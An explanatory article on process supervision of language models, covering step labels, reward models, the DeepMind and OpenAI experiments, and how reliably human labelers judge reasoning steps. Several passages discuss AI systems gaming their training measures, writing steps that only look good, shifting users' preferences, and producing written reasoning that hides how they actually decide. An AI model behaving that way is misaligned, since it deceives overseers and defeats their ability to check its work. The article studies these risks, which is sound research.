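# Does process supervision assume that humans can reliably judge individual reasoning steps?

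## Process supervision and the human judgments it relies on

Process supervision is a way of training or selecting AI systems by giving feedback on each step of their written reasoning, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Similarly, a mathematics teacher marking homework can check only the final answer or check each line of working. Researchers mostly apply the two methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which solve hard problems more often when they write out intermediate reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer.

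Process supervision requires someone to judge whether individual reasoning steps are right, and it is not obvious how reliable that person has to be. If the judge is often wrong, the method might fail outright, or it might only get noisier. Which happens depends a good deal on the goal, and advocates of the method have had rather different goals.

A *step* is one unit of written reasoning that is rated separately, usually a line or a short paragraph. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision at DeepMind, reported in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They treat a solution as a series of lines ending with the final answer, so process supervision in their sense covers the answer too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the larger OpenAI study that followed, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023)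 first trained their model to put each step on its own line so that people could rate the lines one by one. The division into steps depends on formatting as much as on logic, and a single line may contain two inferences or none. A *step label* is the rating given to one step. The DeepMind team labelled steps correct or incorrect, and the OpenAI team added a third label, neutral, for ambiguous steps, such as a line that is technically valid but a poor suggestion.

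*The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theory paper on inspecting multi-stage work, formalizes the difference between outcome and process supervision. Under both methods, the learner receives the whole chain of reasoning and its outcome. Process supervision adds only a judgment of each step, given as a label $r_t$ that equals 1 if step $t$ is valid and 0 if it is not. A middle case has a label only at every $k$-th step.

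People are too slow to read everything a model writes, so developers use the labels to train a second model, called a *reward model*, that scores the output instead. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels to score each step of new reasoning. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct.

### From a written solution to a reward

Uesato and colleagues print a solution that shows why someone might check a model's reasoning steps as well as its final answer. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model, which had been trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2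 to get the correct answer, 12. The researchers chose this solution as an example of poor reasoning.

Under outcome supervision, a program compares the final answer, 12, with the answer key and marks the solution correct. An ORM like DeepMind's is trained to predict at each line whether the solution ends in the right answer, so every line is labeled "correct", including the one about two days in a day.

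Under process supervision, a person reads a solution line by line to find the first error. The DeepMind study labeled the lines before the first major mistake correct, and that line and every later one incorrect. The instructions defined a major mistake as a line that either states something incorrect or has to be undone before the correct solution can be reached. Here the labeler should stop at the second line, but it is a mistake only by the first test, because its multiplication is the one the problem calls for. A labeler who reads for sense will reject the line, but one who follows the numbers might accept it, so even in grade-school arithmetic the label depends on how the labeler interprets the step.

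The labels then become training data. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give a standard form for the PRM's score:

$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ is the solution up to and including step $t$, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range between 0 and 1. (The symbol $r_t$ now stands for the model's estimate, where in the theory paper it stood for the label itself.) Training minimizes the loss

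$$-y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the label for the step is "correct" and 0 if it is "incorrect". When the label is "correct", a score of 0.95 costs about 0.05 and a score of 0.10 costs about 2.3, so training pushes the score up. The labeler's verdict enters as $y_t$, and the truth about the step enters nowhere else. If the labeler was wrong, the loss pushes just as hard in the wrong direction.

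A trained PRM scores each step, but comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues define that score as the probability, according to the PRM, that every step is correct, and compute it by multiplying the step probabilities. Suppose a PRM gives the three lines of the face-mask solution 0.96, 0.20 and 0.90. The product is about 0.17. Another solution with the same arithmetic and a sensible second line might get 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97, a product of about 0.88, so it would rank higher. Both solutions end in 12, so checking them against the answer key would not distinguish them.

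Labelers in the OpenAI study stopped at the first wrong step, so the PRM learned to score each step from examples in which all earlier steps had passed. Its scores are then best read as conditional probabilities (that step 2 is correct given step 1, that step 3 is correct given steps 1 and 2), and their product is the probability that all the steps are correct. So multiplying the scores mostly avoids assuming that the steps are independent, which steps in an argument never are. The DeepMind PRM was instead trained to predict whether all the steps *so far* are correct, so its score at the last step already covers the whole solution.

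Lightman and colleagues tried scoring a solution by the product of its step scores and by its lowest step score, which can rank solutions differently. A solution with steps at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70 scores higher than one with three steps at 0.80 by the product (0.68 against 0.51), but lower by the minimum. The product, with neutral labels counted as positive, did best in their tests, but it lowers the scores of long solutions. Thirty steps at 0.98 each come to about 0.55, although no single step looks doubtful.

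Developers use the scores in two ways. They can have a model write many solutions to a problem and keep the one the PRM ranks highest, without changing the model. Or they can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that scored well. In DeepMind's version, the model proposed 96 candidates for the next line, the PRM picked the best, and the process repeated until an answer appeared or the solution reached fifteen lines. The model then trained on the result. Zheng and colleagues describe this process as a loop, because the improved model writes new solutions that people or, increasingly, programs and other models can then label.

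A labeler's habitual error of judgment makes some picks worse when the PRM only ranks solutions, but when the PRM supplies rewards, the same error trains the model writing the solutions to produce the kinds of faulty steps that labelers habitually accept.

### Where the idea comes from

People working on AI safety had informally discussed the distinction between process and outcome before anyone ran experiments on it. Its best-known statement is a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun for Ought, the organization that built the AI research assistant Elicit. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based systems, which rest on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps", to outcome-based systems, in which training adjusts all the parts together until the final results score well. They say that the essay contains almost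 no new ideas and give most of the credit to Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, who led the DeepMind study later that year.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument from usefulness starts with tasks that have no outcomes available for training. Nobody can score a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades until the decades have passed, and policy decisions and theoretical research pose much the same problem. People still trust some conclusions about such tasks because of how they were reached. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules involved. They could hardly have tested many similar telescopes first. If an AI system's work on a long task could be divided into short pieces that each make sense alone, people could give feedback on the pieces. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this reduction "the fundamental problem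 to solve", and their argument depends on solving it. They do not claim that every important task can be divided this way.

The safety argument for process supervision concerns measures that a system can game. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train on proxies, such as ratings or returns, that do not fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good. A capable enough system trained on such a measure will raise it in whatever way is easiest, and corrupting the measurement may be easier than doing the work. This problem might not arise if people built each component of the system for reasons they understood.

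One objection is that step ratings are a measure too, and a system can learn to write steps that merely seem good. Part of the essay's reply is that process-based design should also limit how much opaque computation happens inside each component. That limit mostly disappeared from the proposal when the idea came to mean labeling lines of text. The DeepMind paper makes a narrower safety argument that holds up better. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that trains on its users' total satisfaction. Such an assistant could gain by shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, an action gets no reward for a later shift in preferences, so training does not encourage the assistant to cause one. This depends on what the rating covers and when people give it, so the incentive goes away even if the raters are fairly mediocre.

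According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the method directly trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans" and is more likely to yield reasoning that people can interpret, whereas outcome supervision may reward a bad process that happens to reach a correct answer. Safer methods often reduce performance, an effect known as an alignment tax. OpenAI reported a negative tax, since the process-supervised reward model also picked more correct answers than the outcome-supervised one. It added that nobody knew how well the results would apply beyond mathematics.

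An experiment supports the performance claim, but the safety claims are arguments about a further stage that the experiment left out. Lightman and colleagues kept the solution-writing model fixed and used the PRM only to choose among its solutions, so no model in that study learned to reason differently because people had endorsed its steps. Human endorsement also doesn't guarantee that a step is correct, because labelers make errors.

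Opinion has since become more divided, including among people who worked on the 2023 study. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that the written reasoning of current models is useful for catching misbehavior largely because training does not reward it directly. They list process supervision among the practices that could make that reasoning a less faithful record. They also say it could make models reason in safer ways and allow supervision of tasks that are hard to evaluate, and they call for research on the trade-off. Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the 2023 study, is one of the 2025 paper's senior authors, and two of his co-authors on the earlier study, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed the paper.

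### Four premises

The claims above lean on at least four different assumptions about people and reasoning, which are easy to run together.

- The *judgment premise*: people can tell whether a step is correct, given what comes before it.
- The *ease premise*: judging a step is easier than judging the whole solution or its result.
- The *composition premise*: if every step passes competent review, the conclusion can be relied on.
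- The *correspondence premise*: the written steps are the reasoning that actually produced the answer.

The judgment premise can hold while the ease premise fails, even in ordinary cases. In one problem shown in OpenAI's picture of its labeling screen, a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. A solution sets up x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, cross-multiplies and arrives at 14. Anyone who remembers school algebra can judge each line, so the judgment premise holds. The ease premise fails because it is quicker to check the answer directly: 3 × 14 − 7 is 35, and 14/35 is 2/5. Many problems are hard to solve but easy to verify once somebody offers an answer.

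The reverse happens with a forecast of what a tax reform will do over thirty years. One inference in it, such as that firms will respond to a certain incentive by moving abroad, is surely easier to assess than the whole forecast. But economists may still disagree about that inference and have no way to settle the disagreement, so it can be easier to assess than the forecast and still too hard to assess reliably.

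A chain of reasoning can reach a wrong conclusion even when a human judges every step correctly. Suppose an engineering estimate relies on twenty successive approximations, and a reviewer correctly accepts each one as within 5 percent. If each is 5 percent too high and the errors compound, the final figure is too high by a factor of 1.05 to the twentieth power, about 2.65. Strict mathematical proofs avoid this problem because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. But if a proof belongs to a specialty with a dozen practitioners, most labelers could not judge a single line of it.

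The correspondence premise is independent of the other three. Suppose the fraction problem appeared in a model's training data and the model memorized the answer, 14. The model could still write out the textbook derivation, and each line would be correct, easy to judge, and consistent with the answer, even though the derivation played no part in producing it. This does no harm to a student who wants to learn algebra, but it makes the derivation useless for finding out how the model decides things. Uesato and colleagues warned in the first paper on the subject that written reasoning need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the neural network's activations. They added that this caution is especially important where a model might deceive.

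Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, makes the same point with an imagined AI whose job is to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The AI alternates between thinking and printing a step. Each printed step is the *outcome* of hidden thinking, even though the steps look like a process when read in sequence, so Byrnes describes calling this arrangement process-based as "almost a shell game".

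Korbak and colleagues, however, argue that on hard enough problems, some of a model's real reasoning must appear in the text it writes. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, later layers can pass intermediate results back to earlier ones only through the written text, so any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning has to go through it. They add that other relevant reasoning may not appear there. The correspondence premise looks weakest for easy problems, which a model can solve without writing anything down, and those include much of the arithmetic on which the method was first used.

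Not every use of process supervision needs all four premises. Someone who wants a higher score on a mathematics test doesn't need correspondence, and hardly needs composition, because the PRM's choices can be checked against the answer key. Someone who wants to rely on a conclusion that nobody can check, as in Ought's argument from usefulness, needs both judgment and composition. OpenAI's claim that the method rewards an aligned chain of thought needs judgment, and also needs correspondence if it is meant to apply to the model and not just to the text it writes. The ease premise matters for cost, and for whether step labels are worth collecting when someone could judge the result directly.

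Byrnes discusses a version of the idea, which he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, that deliberately leaves the system's reasoning unjudged. The system may brainstorm for five hours unobserved, without internet access or human contact, and auditors rate only the action it then proposes, before anyone carries it out. Byrnes accepts that this would prevent training from accidentally reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for power. He also grants that it would train the system to propose steps that look better to people than they are, which undermines the assumption that people can judge those steps reliably. He thinks this problem is tolerable for the limited purpose of preventing that one failure, though he doubts that a very capable system could do much of value under these restrictions.

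### How right the labels have to be

The assumption that humans can reliably judge steps has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading requires every label to be right. Formal work often assumes this. *The Critical Horizon*, for example, defines process supervision as providing "the ground truth about each step", with labels from a human expert or a formal verifier whose verdicts are always true. This definition is reasonable in a theory paper because it isolates the value of perfect step labels, but it is a demanding standard for people. Someone who judges 98 steps in 100 correctly, with errors scattered at random, will mislabel at least one step in roughly one in five ten-step solutions.

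On the weak reading, labelers only need to mark correct steps "correct" noticeably more often, on average, than they mark incorrect steps "correct". Suppose labelers are right 80 percent of the time on sound and flawed steps alike, and a PRM reproduces the frequencies of their labels exactly. It will score sound steps at 0.8 and flawed ones at 0.2. If the step scores are multiplied, a sound three-step solution gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and one where only the last step is wrong gets about 0.13. The sound solution still scores four times as high, even though one label in five is wrong.

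The weak reading is less useful than this suggests, however. A flawless three-step solution scores only 0.51, so the score no longer works as the probability that the solution is correct, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject every solution. On the same assumptions, a flawless ten-step solution scores about 0.11, below the flawed three-step one. The example also assumes that labeling errors are random. If labelers regularly accept lines like the one about two days in a day because the multiplication is right, the PRM will learn to rate such lines as correct, and more labels from the same people will reinforce the error.

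In practice, neither of the early teams assumed that every step label was correct. Both screened their labelers and discarded some labels. They could also test the result without trusting the labelers, by counting how often the PRM's choice matched the answer key, but that test requires a key. As a general rule, Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process-based feedback elsewhere. If one follows this advice, step labels are used mostly in the tasks where it is hardest to find out whether they are informative, even on average.

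The same authors write that process-based approaches "both require and facilitate human understanding". Their example of the requirement is the layout of computer chips. An outcome-based system can train on measured power consumption and chip area without anyone knowing why one layout beats another, while rating the individual layout decisions would take detailed expert knowledge. They conclude that for the process-based approach to compete in general, people need to understand more than they do now, whether through AI assistance, work with domain experts, training or better tools. They say the approach also facilitates understanding because human feedback selects for steps that people understand, whereas optimizing for results alone may settle on strategies nobody can follow. That seems right, but a labeler can understand and approve a step that is false, and only experiments on labelers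 can show how often that happens.

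## What labelers were asked to do in the first experiments

Labelers in both the DeepMind and OpenAI studies had help rating individual steps. DeepMind's labelers could read a complete worked solution to each problem, and OpenAI's could see the correct final answer. This was sensible, since both teams wanted accurate labels and were not testing their labelers. But it makes the studies better evidence about what step labels can do for a reward model than about how well people judge steps on their own.

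### Grade-school problems with a worked solution

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, each with a whole-number answer and a human-written solution. They used only one dataset partly because finding people who can evaluate written reasoning accurately, and training them for each new task, is expensive.

Labelers saw the problem, the human-written solution (the *reference solution*) and a solution from the model. Their task was to mark the model's first major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that was incorrect or had to be undone. To judge whether a step has to be undone, a labeler has to know whether the answer can still be reached from it, which is much easier with the reference solution in view.

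At first the team also asked labelers to write a corrected version of the faulty step. The team dropped this, partly because some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had started on a different, valid approach. The reference solution might also have made labelers quicker to reject valid but unfamiliar steps, but the team did not test for that.

Of 91 candidates, 21 joined the pool of labelers. The entry test used model-generated solutions to problems written for children, and three of the researchers had all agreed on the first major mistake in each solution. Candidates had to find that mistake in at least three of four solutions. Someone who finds the right step half the time would pass such a test about 31 percent of the time. If the test alone decided who got in, many of the rejected candidates probably found the right step less than half the time.

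The researchers then had a second person label 20 percent of the training problems, and removed every labeler who agreed with the other person less than 75 percent of the time. This excluded four of the 21 labelers and about a fifth of the data. The researchers checked the disputed cases and found that these four had typically made errors. The remaining data contained 1,560 labeled solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels in total. On the problems with two labelers, the remaining labelers agreed on the first mistake 92 percent of the time. The researchers note that this figure is slightly too high because they had used the same problems to decide whom to remove.

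### Right answers with wrong steps

The study measured *final-answer error*, the share of problems a method answers incorrectly, and *trace error*, the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain at least one wrong step. People had to measure trace error, so two raters judged 200 solutions from each method, using the same interface as before.

Raters rejected one of the solutions to a problem about a baker who wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model added these up to 55 instead of 65 and subtracted 55 from 120 to get 65. It then treated 65 as the number of crates sold and subtracted that from 120 to get a shortfall of 55. This matches the answer key because the mistakes cancel out.

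The methods differed in how the team trained the model and how the team chose among the model's 96 solutions to each problem. In the most outcome-based method, the team gave the model five worked examples in its prompt, then repeatedly trained it on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the most process-based method, the team trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. DeepMind counts this as process-based because the model learns from every step, although nobody rates the steps. To choose a solution, the team used either a majority vote over final answers or a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

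| Training of the model | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error, average | Trace error, both raters to either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
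| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| ORM rewards | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM rewards | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

Without a reward model, training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as training on full solutions, but far more of those answers relied on wrong steps. The human step labels made a small difference. Replacing the outcome reward model (ORM) with the process reward model (PRM) lowered final-answer error from 14.8 to 14.1 percent and trace error from 4.4 to 3.5 percent.

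The step labels were informative. When the team let the system decline the 30 percent of problems with the lowest PRM scores, final-answer error fell from 14.1 to 2.7 percent. A cheap substitute for human labels, a program that labels steps by comparing intermediate numbers, did somewhat worse, with a final-answer error of 15.9 percent.

The last column of the table gives a range because the two raters often disagreed. The lower figure counts a solution as faulty only if both raters found a mistake, and the upper figure counts it if either did. For the model trained on final answers alone, with a majority vote, the range is 7.9 to 31.7 percent, so the raters disagreed about nearly one solution in four. The method with the lowest average trace error, 3.4 percent, has a lower figure of zero, so its errors consist entirely of solutions that one rater rejected and the other accepted.

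The broad result holds despite this disagreement, because the methods trained only on final answers do worse than imitation with a PRM whichever way one counts. Smaller differences, such as 3.4 against 3.8 percent, mean very little. Some of the rejections were also questionable. The researchers printed five randomly chosen solutions that raters had marked as faulty, and said they would have accepted one, which the rater had rejected because of a blank step before the final answer.

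On these solutions the raters agreed 87 percent of the time about whether the whole solution was correct, compared with 92 percent on the training problems, where the task was to name the first wrong step. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.34 on these solutions, compared with 0.915 on the training problems. Most of these solutions were correct, so two raters who approved solutions at random, at their usual rates, would have agreed about 80 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues explain the drop by saying that a solution with a wrong answer often has a fairly clear-cut mistake, whereas a doubtful step on the way to a right answer can be more subtle.

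### A reward model that learned more than its labels

The DeepMind team trained the ORM on labels that depend only on the final answer. On solutions that people had also rated, its predictions agreed with the human step labels on 85 percent of steps and with the outcome labels on only 77 percent, which surprised the team.

Suppose a six-step solution has a mistake in the fifth step and reaches a wrong final answer. Its outcome labels mark all six steps incorrect, while a person marks the first four correct. An ORM that has learned to recognize mistakes will score those four steps highly, matching the person's labels rather than the kind it was trained on. Some of the gap could come from early steps like these, since no one can tell from the second step that the fifth will be wrong. But the researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at last steps, where the two kinds of label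 differ only if a solution reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Their explanation is that recognizing a correct step is simpler for the model than working out the answer internally and comparing. They caution that this may not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, so a model that learns to predict right answers also learns a good deal about right steps. In other settings, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome.

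This mildly supports the premise that people can reliably judge reasoning steps. The ORM's judgments largely matched the labelers' even though it had been trained without human step labels, which would be surprising if the labelers' judgments were mostly noise. The two sets of judgments were not fully independent, since the labelers had the reference solution and the ORM learned from the answer key. The agreement also means that in grade-school arithmetic, human step labels added little that a model could not learn from the answer key.

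### Competition problems with the answer shown

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a collection of competition problems considerably harder than those in GSM8K. In 2023 they released *PRM800K*, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels, roughly eighty times as many as DeepMind had. The labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The researchers showed labelers the correct final answer but withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing them toward one path, as seems to have happened when DeepMind asked for corrections. The researchers provided the answer because it can sometimes help labelers to "resolve their own misunderstandings", so they expected some labelers to misjudge steps without it.

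In the first phase, which produced about 5 percent of the labels, labelers rated several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. In the second phase, labelers read complete solutions and stopped at the first step they rated negative.

The researchers had labelers stop at the first mistake partly to make the comparison with outcome supervision fairer. Both methods then show that every step of a correct solution is correct and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, but process supervision also shows where the mistake is. The other reason was to limit the labelers' work. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an easy way to check the answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. If so, labeling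 steps up to that mistake takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, which is a weaker claim than the ease premise.

Before the second phase, every labeler took a screening test of 30 questions. The researchers had marked in advance which steps it would be reasonable to call incorrect, and they admitted only people who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. They also mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each round of labeling, removed people whose labeling quality fell too far, and used labelers' common mistakes to prepare training material. The paper does not report how often two labelers agreed on the same solution, so readers cannot compare its agreement rate with that of the DeepMind study.

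The team also chose which solutions labelers would see, because labels on solutions with obvious errors are less useful. In each of ten rounds, they had the model write many solutions per problem, ranked them with the best PRM so far, and sent labelers the highest-ranked solutions with wrong final answers, which they called "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. Each one had to contain at least one bad step that the PRM had failed to penalize. Only 13 percent of the solutions in this phase ended in a correct answer, although 74 percent of the steps were correct.

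The notes to *PRM800K* include one labeled solution in full. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The correct answer is 40,000, but the model answered 320,000. Anyone can reject that answer without reading the solution, since a factor of 200,000 cannot be larger than 200,000. Finding the mistake takes longer. The first two lines state the goal and a plan, and the third wrongly equates 200,000 with 2⁵ · 10⁴, which is 320,000. In about four and a half minutes, the labeler rated the first two lines zero and the third minus one, and also rated four alternative versions of the third line, one of which repeated the false equation.

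### What the labels meant

The paper's main text uses the neutral label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones. Its appendix on labeling instructions instead defines a neutral step as one that is appropriate in context, reasonable, correct, and limited to computations that a reader can easily verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress toward the solution, and every other step is negative.

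These definitions lead to different labels for ordinary lines. "I want to find the largest positive integer that divides both" is correct and reasonable, so it would be positive under the main text's definition, but it is neutral under the appendix's because it only restates the problem. The labeler in the published example followed the appendix, and the rating appears beside a note that the line is not incorrect but makes no progress. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the main text's definition but would probably be negative under the appendix's.

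Counting neutral labels as positive or negative made little difference to the main result. Lightman and colleagues scored solutions both ways, and the share of problems solved was 78.2 percent when neutral labels counted as positive and 77.4 percent when they counted as negative.

The appendix's requirement that steps be easy to verify seems more important. Labelers mark a correct step negative if its computation is hard to verify, so they don't have to work out whether a difficult step is true. This rule is reasonable if the goal is for models to explain themselves clearly, and it probably makes labels more consistent. But a positive label then means that a step is both correct and easy to check, and a PRM trained on such labels will learn to mark down correct steps that are hard to check along with errors. The rule also limits what the dataset can show about human judgment, because labelers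 could reject the steps that would have tested them most.

### The PRM's results and the simulated labeler

For the main test, a model built on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The PRM's top choice had the correct final answer on 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the ORM's choice and 69.6 percent for the most common answer. The PRM's advantage grew with the number of solutions. The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 72.9 percent correct, compared with 63.8 percent for the ORM and 61.3 percent for the most common answer.

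This looks like a much stronger result for step labels than DeepMind's. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains most of the difference, because in their experiments a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and then did better as the number of labeled solutions grew. Both teams' findings fit that pattern.

The main test was not a controlled comparison. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as the PRM's, while the PRM trained mostly on wrong solutions that the team had picked for being convincing. A fair comparison would require training both models on the same solutions. Paying people to label enough data for many such experiments would have cost too much, so the researchers used their large PRM as the labeler.

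The researchers trained three sets of smaller reward models on the same solutions. The first set used step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it judged incorrect. The second used the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which was "correct" only if every step passed. The third used labels based on whether the final answer was correct. Because the large PRM tended to judge steps too generously, the researchers counted a step as incorrect whenever the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20 percent.

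Step labels did best at every size of training set. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came next, ahead of answer checking, which rewards solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. This is the cleanest evidence in either study that step-level feedback trains a reward model better than solution-level feedback from the same judge. But the judge was a neural network trained on human labels. It no doubt copied some human errors, but it applied one fixed threshold throughout, and its judgments weren't subject to fatigue or lapses in attention.

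The same simulated labeler produced the estimate for *active learning*, which means choosing examples to label by how useful they are likely to be. Training sets made up mainly of convincing wrong solutions were about 2.6 times as data-efficient as randomly chosen ones. This estimate compares the slopes of two fitted lines, and the model trained on the largest actively chosen set fell slightly below its line. The ratio might well be different with human labelers, because they are most likely to miss convincing errors, and each missed error would make a training example misleading.

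The large PRM missed some errors of this kind too. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have five balls in five different colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. In the model's solution, there are five ways to exchange a matching pair, one for each color, out of 30 possibilities, which gives 1/6. But Bob now has two balls of the color Alice gave him, so there are ten ways, and the answer is 1/3. The faulty step sounds plausible, and the PRM accepted it. A person who knew the answer was 1/3 would at least know to look for a missing factor of two.

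### Finding a mistake that is known to be there

Noticing that a solution contains an error (*detection*) is a different task from identifying the step where it occurs (*localization*). In the second phase of OpenAI's labeling, about 87 percent of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, and labelers could see the correct answer. In most cases, then, they could know there was a mistake before reading the steps, and only had to locate it. Similarly, DeepMind's training labels covered only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and its labelers could compare each solution with a correct one.

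In DeepMind's evaluation, by contrast, every solution had the right final answer. The raters still had the reference solution, but they could no longer spot an error by noticing a wrong final answer. This was the only part of either study in which people mainly had to detect errors, and kappa was 0.34. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.915 from the training problems, because it measures agreement about a whole solution, while the 0.915 measures agreement about the location of the first mistake. The mistakes were probably more subtle as well. Even so, the result suggests that people are much less consistent when the final answer doesn't reveal that there is an error.

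A wrong final answer shows a labeler that some step is wrong, but not which one. In the problem about 20!, the labeler had to recognize that the first two lines were harmless and the third was false, which the number 40,000 does not show. An ORM also learns which solutions end in wrong answers, so anything more that step labels taught had to come from the labelers' judgments of individual steps. The controlled comparison suggests that this extra information is valuable, since step labels beat whole-solution labels from the same source. A PRM trained on 75,000 human-labeled solutions probably could not have supplied useful labels to other models if the labelers had been guessing.

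The two studies show that people who know the answer and have passed a screening test can produce step labels good enough to train a useful reward model. OpenAI called its PRM "much more reliable" than the ORM, meaning that the PRM more often picked a solution with the right final answer. Neither team had labelers rate the same solutions with and without seeing the answer, so the studies don't show how much the labelers' accuracy depended on it. Lightman and colleagues expected that final answers would often not be easy to check in more complex domains. In those domains, nobody could give labelers the answer beforehand.

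## How often experts agree on which step is wrong

To test whether experts can reliably judge reasoning steps, most researchers have several experts judge the same solutions and report how often they agree. A more direct test would give experts many steps already known to be correct or incorrect and count how many they judge correctly. Few studies of step labels do this, because for hard problems, expert judgment is usually the only way to know whether a step is correct.

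### What an agreement rate can show

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to misread, because judges who approve nearly everything will often agree without looking. Suppose two people read the same 100 solutions, each approves 90, and they give the same verdict on 88. If they had approved solutions at random at those rates, they would both have approved 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) and both rejected 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), so they would have agreed 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond that:

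$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two readers' kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each had approved 50 of the 100, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 88 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. DeepMind's kappa of 0.34 came from raters who, like the two readers, approved most solutions. Chance agreement is lower when judges have to name a step, since two people choosing at random among ten steps would match only one time in ten.

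Both figures measure agreement, and even high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two labelers who both accept the line about "2 days in a day" agree, but both are wrong. Low agreement does limit accuracy. When two people name different steps as the first error, at most one of them is right, so a pair who agree in 40 percent of cases can average at most 70 percent accuracy. This assumes that each solution has exactly one right verdict, which is not always clear.

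### Doctoral-level annotators and competition problems

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest published set of expert verdicts on first errors. A team at Alibaba built the benchmark to test how well AI systems find mistakes in mathematics. It includes 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K and MATH, the two collections used in the first experiments, and from two harder ones, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, annotators marked the earliest error or recorded that there was none.

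In one example, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its next step correctly describes cosine as symmetric about 180° but gives the formula as cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false. The annotators marked that step as wrong. Someone who remembers the cosine graph might accept the description and overlook the error in the formula, but a trained mathematician should catch it.

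All the annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, passed an examination and completed a tutorial. They only had to find errors in solutions, not solve the problems. They still became "quite hesitant" when they were unsure how a problem ought to be solved, and they worked more slowly and less well. The team then gave them the reference solutions and answers, but told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step. The published agreement figures come from annotators who had this help. The trouble these experts had without it is a problem for the assumption that humans can reliably judge individual steps on hard material.

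Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same verdict. It discarded solutions on which no three agreed. In the table below, "flawed" solutions are those with an error marked in the final label.

| Problem set | Flawed solutions: first three annotators unanimous | Flawed solutions: five annotators needed | Error-free solutions: first three unanimous | Right-answer solutions containing an error |
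|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

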